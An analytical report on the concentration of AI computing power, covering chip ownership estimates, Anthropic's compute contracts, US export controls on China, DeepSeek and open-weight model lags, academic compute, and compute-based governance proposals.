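No company publishes a full list of its accelerators. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing the sellers' reported revenue by estimated prices. It then uses several kinds of evidence to assign Nvidia's chips to owners.

Nvidia regularly reports that large cloud companies (hyperscalers) account for about half of its data-center revenue. Analysts estimate each company's share. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attribute 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data centers brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so Microsoft accounted for about 21% of data-center sales.

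Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other buyers, by about 5% to 10% if SemiAnalysis is right, so their share of chips is larger than their share of revenue. Epoch corrects for this with

**correction = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, about 50%, and d is the discount. The correction is between 1.03 and 1.06, which raises Microsoft's share of the chips to about 22%.

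Epoch used capital expenditure to check its estimates of who owns the chips. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, the share of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen during a boom in AI spending. Epoch found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. It also estimated CoreWeave's fleet from the electrical capacity the company reported. At typical rental prices, a fleet of that size would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

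The estimates for the hyperscalers are less secure than the one for CoreWeave:

- The analysts' figures date from 2024 and January 2025, but Epoch had to stretch them over the rest of 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power as the year before.
- Nvidia changes its categories. In most quarters it reported on "large cloud service providers", which Epoch takes to exclude Meta, and in January 2026 it switched to "hyperscalers", which include Meta.
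- Epoch's evidence on AMD's customers comes mostly from one research firm. It gives Meta 50% of AMD's main AI chips, with an interval of 30% to 60%.
- Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server maker, and the server can take weeks or months to reach a data center and start work.
- The H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic, so it ignores memory and software.

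In an earlier edition of the ownership estimate, the five companies' share was about two thirds, up from about 60%. The revision changed the latest figure by roughly four points, but the rise since early 2024 was six to eight points in both versions, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact level.

Epoch AI treats the company that controls a data center as its owner, even if outside investors own part of the building or the chips. The TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom will be harder to classify, because it isn't obvious which company, if either, should count as the owner.

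### Who used the chips at the end of 2025

A company that owns chips may rent them out, and a developer may own none of the chips it uses. Epoch AI therefore makes separate estimates of the computing power that five large developers used in December 2025 for research, training and serving.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity |
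| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips and a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Capacity of its data centers |

OpenAI probably had slightly more than Google DeepMind, but the intervals overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

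Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the 1.9 gigawatts that the company disclosed. It assumed roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, based on the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, which gives a total of about 1.7 million. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, for which they gave 384,000 and 506,000.

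The figure for DeepMind depends on how Google divides its chips, which it doesn't publish in detail. Google has said only that about half of its machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch's calculation is

**DeepMind's compute = Google's running chips × (cloud half × DeepMind's share of it + internal half × DeepMind's share of it)**

The median values give 3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57), or about 1.57 million. The shares of 35% and 57% involve a lot of guesswork. Changing only the 57% to 40% gives 1.28 million, and changing it to 80% gives 1.97 million. Epoch's split of Meta's chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose ads and posts is similarly rough and relies partly on analysts' remarks on a podcast.

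The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic's power capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's spending. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but based on the figure in Anthropic's prospectus, its compute bill for 2025 was only 45% as large as OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it may pay less for Trainium chips and TPUs than for Nvidia's chips.

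Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million of the 20 million sold were running at the end of 2025, and the five developers' share was 38%. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and the share would be 51%. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for the developers, so the true share would be somewhat smaller.

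Recommendation systems, image and video generators, robotics, smaller developers and companies running open-weight models use much of the rest.

The large developers' share is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The May analysis by Epoch works through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's total and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold:

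**share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t**

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If those rates continued, the two companies would hold 40% of AI chips after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Long before then, they would be competing with every other user for the same chips, so their growth would have to slow toward that of the whole chip industry.

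### Suppliers that compete and invest

OpenAI rents computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Amazon and Google. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and added SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and others in 2026. Renting let both companies grow far faster than they could have by building their own data centers, but some of their closest suppliers are also competitors. Google sells Gemini, SpaceXAI sells Grok, and Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models.

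According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies could favor their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. Cloud companies also have reasons not to do this, because they earn revenue from Anthropic's models, and Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic.

These stakes give the suppliers little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are mainly strategic business partners. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally elects most of the board. A supplier's influence comes more from the capacity it can offer or withhold, especially when Anthropic cannot meet demand.

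Companies in this market can be each other's customers, owners and competitors at once. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs to Google for $920 million a month, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Robonomics' *SpaceX*. By the same account, Google owns about 6% of SpaceX and competes with SpaceX's AI business. The rent comes to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, nearly three times the $3.96 that SemiAnalysis found for a GB300 in August 2025. The two prices may cover different services, but the gap is consistent with the shortage that Alphabet reported in July.

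### Anthropic's deals and the terms of one of them

The prospectus states how long each of Anthropic's supply contracts runs and whether the company can end it early. The table shows five of the largest, as Tom's Hardware summarizes them.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | about $161.2 billion | five years per lease | Only after a default |
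| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for capacity that doesn't arrive |

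Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The deal included all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly half of what SpaceXAI had been using the previous December. By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

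At that rate Anthropic would pay SpaceXAI about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. But either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would lose the last of the capacity by about the end of June. From December until then it would pay at most about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

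SpaceXAI could also take the chips back in three months, perhaps to train a Grok model. A large training run can last 90 days, so Anthropic might just have time to finish one already under way, but it would then need somewhere else to train the next.

Under its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic can rely on the chips for seven to ten years but owes a minimum payment whether it uses them or not. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have made no such promise. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the second quarter's pace. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could drop only one of the five, the SpaceXAI contract, within months.

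## What developers with fewer chips have managed to build

Anthropic can rent chips from several suppliers at once. Many other developers can't, because US law blocks the sale or they don't have the money. Their models are good evidence on whether chips decide who can build advanced AI, because the developers didn't choose to have fewer chips. Economists call this a natural experiment. China is the largest case and also the hardest to interpret, because outsiders don't know how many chips its companies use.

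### US export rules since October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell the fastest accelerators to China. The department has changed the rules many times since, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under the limits.

| Date | US rules | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict chips that combine high speed with fast links, such as the A100 and H100 | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
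| October 2023 | Restrict chips by speed, and smaller ones by speed per unit of area | Nvidia designs the slower H20 |
| April 2025 | Require a license for the H20 | Nvidia stops selling it to China |
| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Chinese regulators discourage companies from buying it |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allow sales of the H200 to approved customers | China limits imports of it |
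| November 2026 | Restrict the renting of chips abroad | Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China |

The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its direct links to other GPUs carry 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's peak speed, but it reads its memory about 20% faster. Generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so the H20 is good for serving users despite being weak for training.

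The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has over 40% more memory bandwidth. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling it to China. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to US customers, an outside laboratory in the US had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

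Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That many would increase the computing power that Chinese companies own by more than half. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would amount to fewer than 100,000 H200s if each costs $25,000 to $30,000.

Until this November, Chinese companies could also rent chips they couldn't buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centers there sold computing time to customers in China. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that the supplier knows will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule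 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has 989 × 16, or about 15,800 points, so the limit is around 750 H100s.

The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It exempts commercial recommendation systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency behind the rule, argues that its 2023 rule had already outlawed such rentals, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls that claim contestable. The agency also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing chip exports worldwide that it had never enforced.

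### Huawei and China's own chips

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That was a fifth of what Google owned, and China's share had been falling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, partly because Nvidia's H20 sales stopped.

Huawei's output is small by Nvidia's standards. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. A 910C has roughly 80% of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so those chips would be equivalent to fewer than 500,000 H100s. Amazon alone installs more than two million AI chips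 a year.

Software is another obstacle. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run and gone back to Nvidia. It kept the Huawei chips for serving.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) gives the GPU time for the model's final training run on 2,048 H800s and converts it to dollars at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour.

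| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The $5.6 million covers the training run but not salaries, data or the purchase of the GPUs, though many news reports treated it as the price of building the model. DeepSeek had stated that the figure also left out its earlier research and trial runs. At $30,000 each, 2,048 GPUs cost about $61 million, 11 times the cost of the run. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, which DeepSeek has never confirmed. The $5.6 million is best compared with the estimated $40 million for GPT-4's training run, which leaves out the same things except that it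 includes some staff costs.

Meta used about 30.8 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for V3, yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for each token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Per GPU, both runs did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, so DeepSeek used fewer GPU-hours because V3 needed less computation, rather than because DeepSeek got more out of each chip.

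The other design choices made it possible to run such a model on H800s. The model's experts constantly exchange data, and the H800's links are slow. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the exchanges to overlap with the arithmetic and reserved 20 of the 132 cores on each GPU to manage them. They also trained mostly with eight-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory and bandwidth as the usual 16-bit ones. Another technique, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about earlier tokens as it generates text. This data takes up about 70 kilobytes per token in V3, compared with more than 500 in Llama 3.1 405B, which mainly makes V3 cheaper to serve.

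A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it built from V3 with reinforcement learning. It later reported in *Nature* that this step cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, again not counting the research that led to it.

### How far behind Chinese models are

A lag is the number of months between the release of a leading model and the release of the first rival that matches it on the same tests. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so measurements of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag overlap. In the table, CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.

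| Measured by | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), general ability | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (June 2026), general ability | about 6 months |
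| AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. Two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 149.7 and 153.5, so K2.6 was about five months behind. But the uncertainty range for its score, 148 to 159, covers the scores of every leading model from GPT-5, released eight months before K2.6, to GPT-5.5, released three days after.

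The choice of tests matters at least as much. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro about two months behind the best US models, while CAISI put it eight months behind. V4 Pro got 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a private test of converting software from one programming language to another, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may come from testers running open models through outside providers that serve them badly.

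For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested models on 70 short cyber problems and had them try to break into several simulated networks. On the short problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The results cover only cyber skills, and AISI warns that they don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

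Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and it rivals Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). It was weaker than the best US models in the cyber tests reported in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts at writing an exploit, it never took full control of the target program, while the best US models succeeded in about 20. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

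### Why China isn't a clean test

Chinese developers had more chips than official sales suggest, so their lag of four to eight months is weaker evidence that chips matter less than many people think.

High-Flyer bought about 10,000 A100s before the first export rule, and other companies stocked up whenever they expected a new one. Smugglers also supplied over 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2024, according to one very uncertain estimate that Epoch AI cites. Rented chips don't appear in China's share, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a chip to the cloud company that owns it. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His reaction suggests that Chinese companies had rented a significant number of chips.

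The most direct evidence of which chips developers used comes from their models' weights. Before training starts, software fills the weights with random numbers. GPUs generate these in parallel, and the pattern depends on how many cores the chip has, which is 132 in the H100's generation and 148 or 152 in Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue recovered traces of these numbers from published weights and searched for the chip that would reproduce them. He reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

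A match shows which kind of chip created the weights, but it doesn't prove that the same chips trained the model or show where they were. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, renting Blackwells abroad seems to have been legal. DePue estimates that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that he priced some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million, which is roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips at his figure of $70,000 per GPU. The new rule's limit works out to about 300 Blackwells, so a developer could no longer rent clusters like these unless the data center's supplier had a license.

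Chinese developers also learn from American models. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a practice usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, and that about four billion are enough to pass on much of R1's skill at reasoning. Smaller models gain less from distillation. R1 got 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights got 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion got 33.8%. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Part of the efficiency of Chinese models may therefore come from computing that American companies paid for.

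Benchmarks also don't measure the cost of serving a model to customers, since a test needs only one copy of it. In February 2025, weeks after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped selling new API credit to developers because it was short of servers. A company can keep up in training by giving most of its chips to its researchers and still be unable to serve many customers. Releasing a model's weights partly solves this problem, because cloud companies elsewhere can then run the model on their own chips.

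### Universities and non-profits

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024), by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University, surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. They typically had between one and eight GPUs for days or weeks at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. But small machines could do more than many of them assumed. Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took three days on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four GPUs with well-chosen settings could train it in 18 days, using less than half the GPU time.

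Micah Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023). Respondents more often named talent than compute as the main limit on progress, and those who already used the most compute worried about it most. The survey predates ChatGPT, however, and people who can't get a large cluster may choose research questions that don't need one.

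Academics now build few of the best-known models. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. Chips are one reason, but companies also pay far higher salaries and have more engineers and data. The count also leaves out most of what universities do well, such as testing other people's models or inventing methods like FlashAttention, which began at Stanford.

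Governments have started to supply chips directly. The UK's Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that each combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 of the same kind. In the US, a pilot program called the National AI Research Resource has given several hundred research projects time on government and donated machines. These computers are large by academic standards, but many projects share them, and they have far fewer chips than xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 in March 2025.

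A public supercomputer can support a serious training run if its owners give one project enough time. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center trained Apertus, a dense model with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Apertus is nonetheless much weaker than V3. The team used only data whose owners hadn't objected, which reduced the model's quality somewhat, but the comparison also shows how much DeepSeek gained from its engineering.

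The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, trained Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion weights, in about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $2.75 million. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of their training tokens. The institute could afford the work partly because the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together gave it $152 million in money and equipment.

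### Starting from somebody else's model

A developer that starts from an open-weight model skips pre-training. Cursor built Composer this way, and the smallest projects of this kind cost almost nothing. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford (2025) trained an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked answers from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model scored 57% on a hard mathematics contest and 60% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 45% and 73% for OpenAI's o1-preview. Brief post-training could bring out problem-solving skill that the base model mostly had already, but it couldn't add much knowledge.

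Larger projects need a cluster, though still a modest one. Prime Intellect, an American startup, used 512 H200s for about two months to train a Z.ai model with 106 billion weights further through reinforcement learning. In the company's own tests, the resulting model, INTELLECT-3, beat Z.ai's version at mathematics, science and coding.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. The company said in its announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that "every gain comes from post-training" on the same base model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas they think nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work.

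Companies that build this way depend on others to keep publishing weights. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has backed away from them, and Alibaba has kept some of its newer models closed. The size of open models is also a problem. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Just holding them in memory takes seven H100s, nearly as many as a typical academic in the Brown survey has.

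### How the lag has moved as the compute gap grew

American companies have widened their lead in chips over the past two years, and the gap in compute per training run has also grown. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Yet the lag in model capabilities hasn't clearly grown. Epoch's two estimates of the lag for open-weight models, three months and then four, are too close to show a change. The estimated range for cyber skills fell, then rose slightly on a different set of tests.

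Epoch's estimates of training compute show how weakly compute has tracked results from one developer to another:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

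Epoch marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute, probably due more to waste in Grok 4's training than to anything DeepSeek did.

A simple model explains why the lag in months changes slowly. Suppose two developers use equally good methods, but one has more compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple what each operation achieves, the effective compute of both grows 15-fold a year. The smaller developer then reaches the larger one's level after

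**lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)**

At 15-fold annual growth, a tenfold compute gap corresponds to a lag of about ten months (ln 10 ÷ ln 15 years), and a 30-fold gap to about 15 months. Measured lags are only four to eight months, which implies that Chinese developers make up a factor of roughly 1.6 to 4 in some other way. Distillation, copied methods and uncounted chips could each account for that factor, and their effects can't be distinguished with the data available.

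The model also suggests that the lag would grow if American companies' new data centers opened a much larger gap. Epoch AI expects the compute gap between the two countries not to narrow for two to three years. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said the AI gap between the countries may be widening.

### What takes a large cluster

Arranged by the chip time each project took, the cases in this section span a factor of more than 50 million.

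| Project | Starting point | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| s1, Stanford | Open-weight model | 7 (H100) |
| Pythia-1B, on four GPUs | From scratch | 1,700 (A100) |
| INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect | Open-weight model | about 740,000 (H200) |
| Olmo 3 32B, Allen Institute | From scratch | 1.4 million (H100) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | From scratch | 2.8 million (H800) |
| Grok 4, xAI | From scratch | about 400 million (H100, estimated) |

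A university can afford the few GPUs needed to adapt an existing model to a narrow task. Renting a thousand to a few thousand GPUs for two months costs millions of dollars, and can produce a general model that writes code and answers science questions about as well as the best closed models did some months earlier. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute succeeded at that scale because they also had strong engineers and had done many trial runs. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they copy published methods.

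The gap is widest in long tasks that a model has to complete without help, such as the simulated network attack, and in problems unlike anything in public tests. Training for such tasks takes a lot of reinforcement learning, with many long rollouts, so a shortage of chips is a plausible cause. Another is that leading American laboratories have more experience with this kind of training.

Serving many users takes large numbers of chips however well a developer designs its model, and so far, being first has too. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the United States. Many of the field's main advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI also says the lead could grow even if the ratio of chips stays the same, because the companies with the best models can run more copies of them on their own research and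 can use a new model before anyone else can learn from its answers.

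## What governments could do about the concentration of chips

Governments already restrict chip exports and pay for public supercomputers. Some researchers also want governments to use chips to supervise AI development, because officials can find and count chips far more easily than data or software.

### Chips as a means of oversight

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and no government can track all the copies. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse a customer and an inspector can count the chips in a building. A large cluster also draws so much power that it is hard to hide. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia each dominate a stage of production, so a government needs help from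 only a handful of companies.

A government that knows who holds the chips can tell who could train a large model. It could steer chips toward public research, or deny them to a developer that breaks the rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, one of the largest users of chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits on compute. The strictest, by Scher et al., would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit DeepSeek-V3 exceeded. It would also regulate clusters of about 16 H100s or more, the number Stanford used to train s1. Two other plans would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's training run. They would also cap the speed of a cluster, one at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s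 and the other at about 100,000. Colossus was already above both caps in March 2025.

### The risk of giving a few people control

Other people see a danger in the same concentration. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep newcomers out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also objects that nobody has a plan for supervising the officials who could shut an AI system down. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes a similar accusation from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that American companies are seeking "regulatory monopolies".

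Much of this argument depends on where the limit is set. A rule that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP exempts nearly all startups and universities, while one that starts at 16 H100s covers ordinary academic groups. Gatekeeping can also occur in an unregulated market. SpaceXAI will soon be able to take back Anthropic's chips with 90 days' notice, without giving any public authority a reason. The objection is stronger when applied to governments, because an official who can refuse a license for safety reasons can also refuse it for political ones.

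### How the EU's 10²⁵ line works

The European Union has the most concrete compute rule in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it has many users.

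The total includes everything meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept two ways of counting it. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and share of peak achieved, or it can count the operations from the model's design, for example using the rule of six operations per weight per token. The developer supplies the figure itself, and the guidelines tolerate an error of about 30%.

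At 35% of peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about eight million H100-hours, or 33 days on 10,000 H100s. At $2 per H100-hour, that costs $16 million. The table compares training estimates for models from earlier sections with the 10²⁵ FLOP line. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and those for Llama and Apertus cover only pre-training.

| Model | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Above the line? |
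|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Apertus | 0.63 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.58 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42 | No |

Newer Chinese models have probably crossed the threshold. DePue's estimate for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is consistent with 3,000 Blackwells running for two months, which would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% of their eight-bit peak.

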